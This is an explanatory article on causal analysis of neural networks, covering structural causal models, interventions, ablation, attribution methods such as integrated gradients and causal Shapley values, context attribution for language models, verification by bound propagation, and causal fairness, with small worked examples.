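# Causal analysis of neural networks: tracing predictions to inputs and to hidden neurons

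## A neural network written as a causal model

Causal analysis of a neural network is the study of how the network's output changes when someone sets a quantity in it to a chosen value and runs it again. Researchers use it to explain predictions, to look for unfairness or hidden triggers planted by an attacker, and to find the parts of a network that produce a fault. The method comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation, which epidemiologists and social scientists also use. The theory is unusually easy to apply to neural networks because their equations already have the form it requires.

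### Neurons, layers and a small example

A neural network is a long formula built from small, repetitive steps called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The function's output is the neuron's activation.

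Neurons sit in layers. The input layer holds the data (such as pixel brightnesses, or a loan applicant's age and income), the output layer holds the prediction, and the hidden layers lie between them. In a feedforward network, numbers pass only from earlier layers to later ones. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the predictions fit a set of examples. Causal analysis usually starts after training, when the weights are fixed.

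Three hidden neurons are enough to work through a surprising number of the difficulties. Let the inputs x1 and x2 each be 0 or 1, and let

- h1 = ReLU(x1)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h3 = ReLU(1 − h1 − h2)
- y = 1 − h3

The neurons h1 and h2 form the first hidden layer, h3 is alone in the second, and y is the output, which has no ReLU. The weights are easy to read off: h2, for example, gives x1 a weight of 1 and x2 a weight of −1. (Nobody trained this network. Its weights are hand-picked to keep the arithmetic short.) With two binary inputs, everything the network ever does by itself fits in four rows:

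| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | h3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The output equals x1 in every row. When x1 is 0, both h1 and h2 are 0, so h3 is 1 and y is 0. When x1 is 1, h1 is 1, the sum inside h3 is at most 0, and y is 1. The input x2 still affects h2, which is 1 on the input (1, 0) and 0 on the input (1, 1). The inputs and outputs alone don't reveal this effect, because they are the same as those of a network that copies x1 and ignores x2.

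### Structural causal models

A structural causal model, or SCM, is Pearl's format for writing down what causes what. It has four parts: endogenous variables, whose values are computed within the model; exogenous variables, whose values are set outside it; a function for each endogenous variable, which computes it from its direct causes, or parents; and a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. The model can be drawn as a graph with an arrow from each parent to its child.

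*Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (Sun, Sun et al., 2022) illustrates the idea with a drug example. A patient's age affects their heart rate, their cholesterol and whether they take the drug. Age also affects recovery directly, and the drug and the patient's condition affect recovery too.

The equals sign in such a model works in one direction only. *A structural causal framework for interventions on evolutionary accumulation models*, a biology paper, describes each equation as a mechanism that assigns a value to the variable on its left, not as an algebraic equality. For example, y = 1 − h3 and h3 = 1 − y are algebraically equivalent but describe different mechanisms. Under the first, changing h3 changes y, but setting y to a new value leaves h3 unchanged.

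A feedforward network can be written as a causal model with almost no additions. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) prove this in a few lines in *Neural Network Attributions*. Each neuron after the input layer is a function of the neurons in the previous layer, and these functions serve as the structural equations. The input neurons are functions of outside variables. The graph has no loops because values only move forward. Sun and colleagues extend the proof to convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, whose neurons are also functions of the previous layer. Recurrent networks, which feed their own earlier state back in, are harder to write as causal models because a model with loops may not determine a single distribution over its variables. Chattopadhyay and colleagues avoid this problem by unrolling the network in time, so that each time step has its own copy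 of every neuron.

For the small network, the structural equations are the four above plus two trivial ones that take x1 and x2 from outside. These equations give six arrows: x1 to h1, x1 to h2, x2 to h2, h1 to h3, h2 to h3, and h3 to y. A standard drawing of the network would also include a line from x2 to h1 with weight zero, but that line is not a causal arrow. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) adopts a definition in which one variable is a parent of another only if some change in the first, with everything else held fixed, changes the second.

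Papers differ in how they treat the inputs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the input as exogenous, whereas Chattopadhyay and colleagues give each input neuron its own equation, which makes it easier to intervene on inputs. This difference is minor, and the choice of input distribution matters much more. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper about false positives in the study of AI systems, defines the causal model as the network together with a distribution of inputs that represents the behaviour under study. The same weights therefore give one causal model on arithmetic questions and another on factual ones, and a neuron's average effect can differ between the two.

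### Setting a value and seeing a value

The notation do(v = a) stands for an intervention that forces the variable v to the value a. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, presents this as replacing the equation for v with v = a and leaving the other equations alone. Everything that depends on v then gets a new value. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) describes the matching operation on the graph, which is to delete the arrows that point into v. In the small network, do(h2 = 1) replaces the second equation with h2 = 1 and cuts the arrows from x1 and x2 into h2. The equations for h1, h3 and y stay the same.

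This is a *hard* intervention. A soft one puts a new function in place of the old one instead of a constant.

Setting a value is different from observing it, as the table shows. Only the row for (1, 0) has h2 = 1, so anyone who observes h2 = 1 can conclude that x1 is 1. Setting h2 to 1 gives no information about x1, which is still 0 on half of the inputs if all four are equally likely. Similarly, y is 1 whenever h2 is 1 in the table, but that alone is not evidence that h2 contributes to y, because x1 affects both.

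### Why a network is easier than a patient

Suppose a treatment x is either given (1) or withheld (0). The individual causal effect for one patient is the outcome with the treatment minus the outcome without it. No patient can do both, so one of the two numbers is always missing. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* gives this its usual name, "the fundamental problem of causal inference". Medicine settles for the average causal effect, or ACE:

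ACE = E[y | do(x = 1)] − E[y | do(x = 0)]

where E stands for the expected value over the population. Even that takes work. A randomised trial can estimate it because, as *Threshold‐crossing*, a paper on clinical trials, explains, random assignment makes the two groups comparable. Without randomisation, age gets in the way, as in the drug example: if age influences both who takes the drug and who recovers, a plain comparison of takers with non-takers mixes up the two effects. The general problem is that the scientist has data and lacks the mechanisms that generated them. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* proves that observational data almost never contain enough to settle questions about interventions.

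With a neural network, the analyst has the mechanisms, and can measure the effect of an intervention on a single input by running the network twice, once normally and once with one value forced, and subtracting the results. Doctors can never observe the equivalent effect of a treatment on an individual patient. Geiger and colleagues contrast networks with weather, brains and economies because researchers can measure and manipulate a network's variables "with perfect precision and accuracy". A network of this kind also has no internal randomness, so the same input and intervention always produce the same result.

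The outcome in these definitions can be a hidden neuron instead of the prediction. For example, when x2 is 0, raising x1 from 0 to 1 raises h2 from 0 to 1, so the individual effect of x1 on h2 is 1. When x2 is 1, the same change leaves h2 at 0, so the individual effect is 0. If both values of x2 are equally likely, the average effect is 1/2, which is not the individual effect for any input.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues define the individual effect slightly differently, as the output with the variable forced to some value minus the output of the untouched network. The difference is minor for a binary variable, because the untouched run is always one of the two runs in the medical definition. But most activations are continuous, so the analyst has to choose which value to force and what to compare it with, and the result can depend on both choices.

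Averages can still need estimating. An analyst can easily enumerate four inputs but not all possible photographs, so a realistic network requires sampling. Asiaee applies a standard inequality to show that, for any score between 0 and 1, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) independent samples are enough to get within ε of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. For a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence, that comes to 738 samples, however large the network is. The analyst must fix the number in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks good breaks the guarantee. More runs can make the sampling error as small as the analyst wants, whereas more data would not remove the bias from an unmeasured confounder in a medical data set.

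The informative causal questions about a network are how large an effect is and on which inputs. Geiger and colleagues point out that, in one sense, all the low-level causal facts are already known, because they are the network's weights and activation functions, but reading these doesn't help most people understand the network. Learning only that one neuron affects another doesn't help much either. According to *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), interventions on single neurons reveal a causal link to every neuron downstream, which just reproduces the network's architecture.

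### Ablation and activation patching

An *ablation* intervenes on a hidden neuron by setting it to a constant, most often zero or the neuron's mean activation over some data set. The word comes from neuroscience, where researchers damage a region of the brain and see which abilities suffer. In the small network, zero ablation sets h1 to 0 for every input. Mean ablation over the four inputs sets h1 to 1/2, a value it never takes without intervention.

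*Activation patching* sets a neuron to the value it took in another run. Suppose the current input is (0, 1) and the other input is (1, 0). The table gives h1 = 1 for (1, 0), so patching h1 means running the network on (0, 1) with h1 forced to 1 and recomputing h3 and y. Once the analyst has picked the other input, a patch is an ordinary hard intervention. Analysts use ablation to learn how the network manages when a neuron no longer responds to the input, and patching to learn what would happen if that one neuron behaved as though the input had been different.

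Researchers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Geiger and colleagues treat "activation patch" as a synonym for their own term, "interchange intervention". They note that some authors count ablations as patches too, and that "ablation" can also mean adding noise or substituting values from a different input.

### Inputs and hidden neurons

An analyst can measure an input's effect on the prediction by forcing x1 or x2 to a chosen value and reading off y. Chattopadhyay and colleagues set out to measure this effect, and their method first removes the hidden neurons from the causal model by substitution. The analyst can also measure a hidden neuron's effect on the prediction by forcing h1, h2 or h3. Such effects are mostly the subject of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how networks compute their outputs. At the finest scale, its methods target the causal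 contribution of specific neurons, according to the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

The two questions have the same formal structure, because a hidden neuron is an endogenous variable like any other and the do-operator applies to it unchanged. However, they need different evidence. The table already contains the result of every intervention that sets an input to 0 or 1. For example, forcing x1 to 1 on the input (0, 0) produces the row for (1, 0). Interventions on hidden neurons can require running the altered network. No row has x1 at 1 and h1 at 0, so the table doesn't show what do(h1 = 0) does on the input (1, 0).

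In 2022, Sun and colleagues observed that existing causality analysis "typically focuses on" the relation from input to prediction, "and not the hidden neurons". This mattered because they wanted to repair trained networks that were unfair, unsafe or contained a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes the network misclassify) by adjusting the weights of a few neurons, without retraining. Analyzing inputs can show that an applicant's gender affects a prediction about income, but it doesn't identify which weights to change.

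There were exceptions, as the word "typically" allows. In 2018, Narendra and co-authors, whom Sun and colleagues cite, had already modelled deep networks as SCMs and estimated the effect of each component on the output. By 2020, Vig and co-authors were intervening inside language models to trace gender bias.

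## Measuring the effect of an input on a prediction

By 2019 researchers could score how much each input contributes to a prediction in many ways. Most relied on gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each input changes slightly. Chattopadhyay and colleagues argued that the score should be a causal effect, and proposed what they believed was the first method to derive one for neural networks from Pearl's theory. They reduce the network to a formula in its inputs, set one input to a chosen value, and average the output over the other inputs.

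### Substituting the hidden neurons away

In the small network, replacing h3 in the equation for y, and then h1 and h2, gives

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 − x2))

Chattopadhyay and colleagues call this marginalising out the hidden neurons. Arrows in the graph now run directly from the inputs to the output. Since y always equals x1 when the inputs are binary, one arrow from x1 to y replaces the six arrows.

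The reduced model gives the right result for every intervention on an input, but it no longer contains h1, h2 or h3, so we can't use it to intervene on them. In a later paper, *Neural Networks Decoded*, Diallo, Belle and Patras (2024) change input features and record how each layer's activations respond, but they still intervene only on the inputs.

### The effect and its baseline

For a binary input, the average causal effect compares two forced values. A pixel or a petal width can take many values, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues define the effect of setting input xi to the value a as

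ACE(xi = a) = E[y | do(xi = a)] − baseline

Their baseline is the average of E[y | do(xi = a)] over all values a in the input's range, treated as equally likely unless the analyst has evidence of a different distribution. They avoid a fixed reference, such as an all-zero input, because adding a constant to every input can change the scores computed from it. If the value of xi makes no difference to the expected output, E[y | do(xi = a)] equals the baseline and the effect is 0 at every a.

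For the small network, we can compute the effects exactly. Suppose all four combinations of x1 and x2 are equally likely. If we force x1 to 0 or 1, y takes the same value whatever x2 is, so raising x1 from 0 to 1 has an average effect of 1. (Measured against the averaged baseline of 1/2, x1 = 1 scores +1/2 and x1 = 0 scores −1/2, which also differ by 1.) If we force x2 to either value, y is 1 in half of the cases, so x2 has an effect of 0.

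This zero depends on the inputs being binary. Suppose the weights stayed the same but x1 were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Forcing x2 to 1 would give y = x1, which averages 1/2. Forcing x2 to 0 would give y = 2x1 up to a maximum of 1, which averages 3/4. The effect of raising x2 from 0 to 1 would then be −1/4.

### Estimating the expectation

For a realistic network, the direct approach is to force xi to a in every training example, run them all, and average the outputs. The analyst has to repeat this for every value of a and every input. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use a second-order Taylor expansion instead, which approximates the network near the average input by a quadratic function:

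E[y | do(xi = a)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Σj Σk Hjk Cjk

Here f is the reduced formula and μ is the average input with its i-th entry set to the value a. H holds the second derivatives of f at μ, and C holds the covariances of the inputs, with the row and column for xi set to zero because a forced input doesn't vary. The first-order terms drop out because the inputs' deviations from their means average to zero. The means and covariances come from the training data and need to be computed only once.

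The formula assumes smooth activation functions, and it fails on the small network, which uses ReLUs. A ReLU has no curvature on either side of its kink, so the correction term vanishes and only f(μ) remains. The mean of x1 is 1/2, so the formula gives f(1/2, 0) = 1 for do(x2 = 0) and f(1/2, 1) = 1/2 for do(x2 = 1). The estimated effect is therefore −1/2, but the true effect is 0. The network never receives the average input (1/2, 1/2), and its behaviour there is a poor guide to its behaviour on the four inputs it does receive.

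Second derivatives are also expensive, since a network with k inputs has k² of them. The authors need only the weighted sum, which they get from differences. They split the covariance matrix into directions v, its scaled eigenvectors, and for each one compute

[f(μ + εv) + f(μ − εv) − 2f(μ)] / ε²

for a very small ε. On a network with four hidden layers trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this took 0.04 seconds per computation against 3.04 seconds for the exact second derivatives, and the two results agreed almost perfectly.

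Finally, they compute the expectation at a series of values of a and fit a polynomial to the results, choosing its degree by Bayesian model selection. This curve, which they call a *causal regressor*, gives the effect at any other value without running the network again. Integrating it over the input's range gives the baseline. The fit also has a variance, and the analyst should sample more values where it is large.

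### What the experiments found

The first test used the Iris data, which contain petal and sepal lengths and widths for three species of iris. In the causal regressors, small petals favoured *setosa*, medium ones *versicolor* and large ones *virginica*. A decision tree fitted to the same data separated the species at similar petal widths. This agreement is reassuring but not conclusive, because the tree describes the flowers, not the network, which could in principle have separated the species in some other way.

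For a sharper test, Chattopadhyay and colleagues simulated sequences of ten to fifteen numbers in which only the first three carried information. Those three clustered around 1 in one class and around −1 in the other, while the rest were noise around 0. A recurrent network, a gated recurrent unit (GRU) with one hidden neuron, learned to classify the sequences with 98.94% accuracy. On a test sequence, the causal attributions for the first three numbers were 0.48, 0.72 and 0. The rival method, integrated gradients, gave all three a positive score.

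Because the zero looked like a mistake, the authors tested it by replacing each number in turn with noise across a million test sequences. Replacing the first changed 1,956 predictions, the second 9, and the third none. They concluded that the network had never used the third number and that correlations between the inputs had distorted the integrated gradients results.

The evidence only partly supports this conclusion. The test results match the zero attribution but not the order of the other two, since the number with the larger attribution changed far fewer predictions. All three numbers carry the same information, so a network that used all of them might still classify correctly after losing one. The plot shows only positive contributions, so a zero on it could stand for a negative contribution.

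For the flight data, they trained a recurrent network to predict an aircraft's trajectory and examined a landing on a slippery runway, where the pilot could not brake in time. Sixty seconds after touchdown, the predicted sideways acceleration depended strongly on acceleration, pitch and roll over the preceding seven seconds, which agreed with the flight data recorder report. The attributions for a normal landing had no particular structure. Integrated gradients did not separate the two flights as clearly, but this comparison covers only two landings.

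Another experiment applied the method to a network that generates images of digits, in which a known input selects each digit. Each of these inputs had a positive effect on the pixels where its digit appears. This was the only experiment in which the right answer was known from the network's construction.

### Is integrated gradients biased?

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017. The method compares an input x with a baseline input x′. It moves in a straight line from x′ to x, averages the gradient for each feature along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature has moved:

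IGi = (xi − x′i) × (average of ∂f/∂xi between x′ and x)

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Analysts can apply the same calculation to hidden neurons.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues criticise the method with the function y = ab, the baseline (2, 2), and the inputs (3, 5) and (3, 100). The exact scores are easy to work out:

| Input (a, b) | Change in y from the baseline | Score for a | Score for b |
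|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | 15 − 4 = 11 | 1 × 3.5 = 3.5 | 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 |
| (3, 100) | 300 − 4 = 296 | 1 × 51 = 51 | 98 × 2.5 = 245 |

Feature a is 3 in both inputs and 2 in the baseline, yet its score rises from 3.5 to 51. The paper calls this misleading and attributes the entire change in y to b.

That is true of the change from (3, 5) to (3, 100), but integrated gradients compares each input with the baseline (2, 2), and a differs from its baseline value in both. Raising a from 2 to 3 increases the output by b, which is 5 for the first input and 100 for the second. The score for a is midway between this increase and the increase at the baseline, where b is 2. The score changes with b because the effect of a depends on b.

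The average causal effect (ACE) of raising a from 2 to 3 is the mean of b over the data. If that mean is 50, the effect is 50 for both inputs. This number describes what raising a usually does, but it is a poor description of the input (3, 5), where raising a adds 5. The example therefore does not show a bias, because integrated gradients is a local measure and ACE is an average over inputs. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023), which shares an author with the 2019 paper, accepts that integrated gradients can be viewed as computing individual causal effects.

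Averaging can also hide an input's effect completely. Let y be 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1 (the XOR function), with all four combinations equally likely. Forcing either input to 0 or 1 leaves the average output at 1/2, so both inputs have an ACE of 0, although changing either one always flips the output. ACE is designed to measure the strength of each cause, not to divide up a prediction, so it isn't complete either.

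A better complaint about integrated gradients is that its scores depend heavily on the baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0) instead of (2, 2), a and b each score 7.5 for the input (3, 5). But ACE depends similarly on the distribution chosen for the other inputs.

### Inputs that cause one another

Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume that no input causes another. Inputs may be correlated through a common cause, but setting one to a chosen value must not change the distribution of the others. They defend this assumption with the example of images, where someone can paint over one patch without changing the pixels next to it.

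The assumption fails in a recurrent network that feeds its outputs back in as inputs, as in the flight experiment. There the authors force the value, let the network simulate the rest of each trajectory, and recompute the means and covariances from the results. It also seems to fail for most tables of facts about people, where education affects occupation and both affect income. (The same difficulty arises in deciding which input values caused a single decision.)

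Whether averaging over the other inputs fails when features cause one another depends on what the intervention changes. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes a feature of the world from the number entered into the program. Entering a different education level into an income model doesn't change anyone's occupation or the program's other inputs. The inputs to an ordinary feedforward network therefore never cause one another, so it is correct to average over the others as they naturally occur.

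In the small network, changing x2 in the world can have a different effect from changing only the network's second input. Suppose that x2 determines x1 in the world, so that the two are always equal. Changing x2 in the world from 0 to 1 then changes x1 as well, and y rises from 0 to 1. Changing only the network's second input, with all four input combinations now equally likely, has an average effect of 0, as before. Someone repairing the network needs the effect of changing the input alone, while someone deciding what to change in the world may need the effect of changing x2 there, provided that the network is a good model of the world.

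People who use attributions often confuse a feature's effect on a model's prediction with its effect on the phenomenon being predicted. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists claims from published applied papers that no standard attribution method supports without strong extra assumptions about how the data arose, for example that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon".

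Reddy and colleagues want the network itself to represent causal relations between its inputs. In their example, socioeconomic status affects education and job role, and all three affect income. On grounds of fairness, one might allow status to influence predicted income through education and job role but not directly. To separate these routes, they define two effects of raising a feature from a baseline value to a new one:

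- The *direct effect* is the change in the expected output when the feature takes its new value, while the features it causes keep the values they had under the baseline.
- The *indirect effect* is the change when the feature stays at its baseline, while the features it causes take the values they would have had under the new one.

They describe the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which holds only when the feature does not interact with the features it influences. If the output is x1 × x2 and x2 copies x1, raising x1 from 0 to 1 has a direct effect of 0, an indirect effect of 0 and a total effect of 1.

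An ordinary network has no connections between its inputs, so every indirect effect is zero. Reddy and colleagues add such connections wherever a known causal graph has an arrow. Training then alternates between the original network and the whole network, with a penalty when the new connections predict a feature badly. The method involves training a new network, and it requires that no unmeasured factor influences several of the variables.

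On synthetic data with a known answer, the average error in the total effect was 0.06, compared with 0.08 for the 2019 method and 0.11 for integrated gradients. Removing the extra connections raised the error to 0.08. The gain was larger on protein data (0.22 against 0.71). The third test used data on the fuel consumption of cars, for which the true causal graph was unknown, so the authors drew one from domain knowledge and asked GPT-3.5 to check the arrows. The reliability of the errors measured in that test depends on how accurate the graph is.

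### Causal Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its players. To apply it to a prediction, the analyst starts from the average output and sets the features to their actual values one at a time, recording the change in expected output at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the change at its step, averaged over all possible orders of setting the features. The values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output.

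At each step some features have not yet been set, and the analyst has to decide how to average over them. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, use the distribution that would result from intervening in the world:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(XS = xS)]

where S is the set of features set so far. Janzing and colleagues would use the unchanged distribution of the remaining features, which gives *marginal* Shapley values. A third option is to condition on the observed values, as if the analyst had seen them and not set them. Janzing and colleagues show what goes wrong with an algorithm that returns x1 and ignores x2. If the two inputs are always equal and each is 1 half of the time, conditioning gives x2 a Shapley value of 1/4 when both are 1, because seeing x2 reveals x1.

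Predicting bicycle rentals illustrates the causal version. Suppose that season x1 and temperature x2 both average zero, and that season affects temperature, so the expected temperature in a given season is αx1. The model predicts rentals as βx2 and does not use the season.

If the analyst sets the season first, the expected prediction changes by αβx1, and setting the temperature then adds βx2 − αβx1. If the analyst sets the temperature first, the expected prediction changes by βx2, and setting the season then adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders attributes ½αβx1 to the season and βx2 − ½αβx1 to the temperature. An *asymmetric* version uses only the order in which causes precede effects, and attributes αβx1 to the season, while the marginal version attributes zero to it.

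Heskes and colleagues applied this to a model, built from decision trees, that predicts bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was nearly the same (about 13 °C), and the model predicted similar numbers of rentals (6,117 and 6,241). Marginal values attributed both predictions to temperature in nearly the same way. Causal values also reflected that 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December.

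To compute these Shapley values, the analyst has to supply at least a partial causal order of the features. For features that share a place in that order, the analyst must also say whether their correlation comes from a common cause or from influence on one another. The resulting values still differ from ACEs because, as Reddy and colleagues point out, a Shapley value averages over interventions on many sets of features, whereas an ACE involves an intervention on one feature. On the XOR function, each input has a Shapley value of 1/4 when the output is 1, although its ACE is 0.

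Researchers also disagree about how to divide the credit. In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that the symmetric version sets a feature to its value without the cause that produced it, and that the asymmetric version prevents a cause from gaining credit in combination with its effects. They instead assign credit to the arrows between features. These disputes are about how to divide a total fairly, so further experiments on the network would not settle them.

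### Input attribution in 2025 and 2026

Some recent methods compute causal attributions efficiently enough to handle thousands of inputs. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) replaces the straight path of integrated gradients with one consistent with a causal graph. It trains a simple model to predict each feature from its causes, then uses that model to pass credit from the feature back to those causes.

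On synthetic data, the new method's ranking of the features without causes of their own matched the true causal effects almost perfectly. Causal Shapley values were almost as accurate, but took hours rather than minutes. The test was easy, since the model was linear and both methods were given the true equations linking the features. The new method was also run on up to 6,941 genes, whereas Heskes and colleagues had tested seven features.

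The method still works when the graph has extra arrows, but it performs worse when arrows are missing or reversed. It can also assign importance to a feature that the network never uses, if that feature causes one that the network uses. Michiels and colleagues describe the method as "true to the data rather than to the model" and advise against using it to debug a model.

For language models, measuring the effect of an input is usually called *context attribution*, and the inputs are the words of a prompt or documents supplied with it. The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes one piece of the context and measures how the probability of the original response changes. This change is an individual causal effect, with removal as the intervention. According to *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), researchers judge attribution scores by removing the top-ranked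 pieces to see how far the probability falls, and by checking whether the scores predict the effects of other removals.

A prompt of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) would need 100,000 runs. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that far fewer can be enough. Their method, like the 2019 one, uses a Taylor expansion, but in variables that gradually switch off each token. They estimate the higher-order terms from derivatives in random directions. The number of evaluations needed for an error proportional to ε grows as √(log(1/ε))/ε, regardless of the prompt's length. They also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do substantially better.

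The guarantee requires the higher-order terms to shrink quickly. Measurements on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, were consistent with this condition. But there is no agreed way to switch a token off partially, and some ways would violate the condition.

Some inputs to a language model also cause others, because the model writes one token at a time and reads its own earlier tokens as input. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) applied integrated gradients to answers to 120 questions and found that the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution, against 25% for the question. The question had shaped those earlier tokens, so its lower share does not mean that it mattered less.

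Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If credit is divided among all the preceding text, most of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est". If it is divided among only the words of the prompt, most goes to "black". Holding the generated words fixed in this way isolates the prompt's direct effect on the next word. To include the prompt's indirect effect, the analyst has to change the prompt and have the model generate its answer again.

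## Causality in verification and in explaining single decisions

An average causal effect can be zero even when changing an input always flips the output, as the XOR function shows. Instead of averaging, a neural network verifier tries to prove that a network's outputs meet a condition for every input in a stated region, so a single exception refutes the claim. Causal analysis and verification developed mostly separately, but the newest method for finding the causes of a single decision is built from verification techniques.

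### Proofs and counterexamples

Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, writes each property as a *precondition*, which describes a set of inputs, and a *postcondition*, which describes what must be true of the outputs. A counterexample is an input that meets the precondition but whose output breaks the postcondition.

The most studied property is robustness. Its precondition might be that every pixel is within 0.1 of its value in a given photograph, and its postcondition that the label stays the same. Another well-known example is a property of a network that steers an aircraft away from collisions. The network scores each possible action and takes the one with the lowest score. If the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and far slower, the score for doing nothing must be below 1,500. Nobody can write a postcondition for recognising cats in general,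 so verifiers work on narrower properties like these. Albarghouthi argues that choosing the properties is harder than proving them.

These properties concern the network's inputs and outputs, "but not the internals of the network". In causal terms, a robustness proof shows that no intervention on the input within the region changes the label. It covers every individual effect, so effects in opposite directions can't cancel each other out.

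### Interval bound propagation

A region usually contains too many inputs to run one by one. Interval bound propagation replaces each number in the network with an interval that is certain to contain it. To add two quantities, the verifier adds their lower ends to get the new lower end, and their upper ends to get the new upper end. Multiplying by a negative weight swaps the ends. The verifier applies a ReLU to each end separately.

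Suppose we want to prove that the small network's output is at least 1/2 whenever x1 is between 1/2 and 1 and x2 is between 0 and 1. The intervals are:

- h1 = ReLU(x1) lies in [1/2, 1].
- x1 − x2 lies in [−1/2, 1], so h2 lies in [0, 1].
- 1 − h1 − h2 lies in [−1, 1/2], so h3 lies in [0, 1/2].
- y = 1 − h3 lies in [1/2, 1].

This proves the property with about as much arithmetic as two ordinary runs. The calculation also gives an interval for each hidden neuron. The interval for h2 contains every value that h2 takes for the permitted inputs, but it doesn't show what would happen to y if someone forced h2 to one of those values.

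The intervals always contain every possible value, but they are often much too wide because interval arithmetic ignores relations between quantities. Albarghouthi gives the example of a network that adds x to −x. The output is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1 the method returns [−1, 1]. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that the bounds can be "quite weak" for networks in general. They trained networks to keep the bounds tight, which made the method useful on much larger image classifiers.

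### Branch-and-bound

When the bounds are too wide to settle the question, the verifier can split the region and bound each part separately. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, use a network with two hidden neurons as their running example:

- a = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- b = ReLU(−x1 − x2)
- y = −a − b

Both inputs range from −2 to 2, and the task is to prove that y is always greater than −5. The sum x1 + x2 lies in [−4, 4], so a and b each lie in [0, 4] and y lies in [−8, 0], which is too wide a range to prove the claim. For y to reach −8, a and b would both have to be 4, but they are never both positive.

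Splitting each input's range at 0 is enough to finish the proof:

| x1 | x2 | a | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 4] | 0 | [−4, 0] |
| [0, 2] | [−2, 0] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [−4, 0] |
| [−2, 0] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [−4, 0] |
| [−2, 0] | [−2, 0] | 0 | [0, 4] | [−4, 0] |

The output is at least −4 in all four parts, so the property holds. If the property had been that y is always greater than −3, the input (2, 2) would be a counterexample, since it gives y = −4.

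Branch-and-bound keeps a list of unsettled regions. It discards a region once the bounds prove the property there, stops if it finds a counterexample, and splits the remaining regions. Bunel and colleagues also split on hidden neurons, separating the inputs that turn a chosen ReLU off (its output is 0) from those that turn it on. This works better for images, which have too many pixels to split one at a time.

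Splitting on a hidden neuron is closer to observation than to intervention. It groups inputs by whether the neuron is on or off and leaves the neuron's equation unchanged. An ablation, by contrast, sets the neuron to 0 on every input, including those that would normally turn it on.

Given enough time, these methods can answer every question of this type. But the problem is NP-hard, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe verification as an open problem. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines branch-and-bound with linear bounds on neurons, which are tighter than constant bounds. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but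 real networks run on rounded numbers, so the organisers re-ran every proposed counterexample in one fixed software environment.

Causal analysis has had a small role inside verifiers. Loose bounds cause false alarms, in which a verifier can't prove a property that is true. A master's thesis by Nguyen (2022), *Deepcause*, uses a causal method to identify the parts of the verifier's approximation most likely to cause these false alarms, and then refines those parts. The resulting tool outperformed two established verifiers on all the networks tested. However, it looks for faults in the verifier's approximation, not causes of the network's prediction.

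### Fairness as a causal question

Sun and colleagues (2022), who observed that causality analysis usually stops at the inputs, named verification as one of its existing uses. They cite *Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) for this. That paper measures how much of a difference in outcomes between two groups comes from each of several causal routes. It doesn't verify networks in the sense above, and Sun and colleagues describe it accurately later in their paper as a fairness metric.

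Kusner and co-authors had proposed a simpler causal definition, *counterfactual fairness*, a year earlier, in 2017. The survey *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020) explains that a decision is fair to a person under this definition if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. To check this, the analyst infers the background factors that fit the person's data, changes the group, and recomputes everything that depends on it, including the decision. A lender that never looks at gender can still fail this test. If the lender uses occupation, and gender affected the applicant's occupation, the counterfactual applicant may get a different decision.

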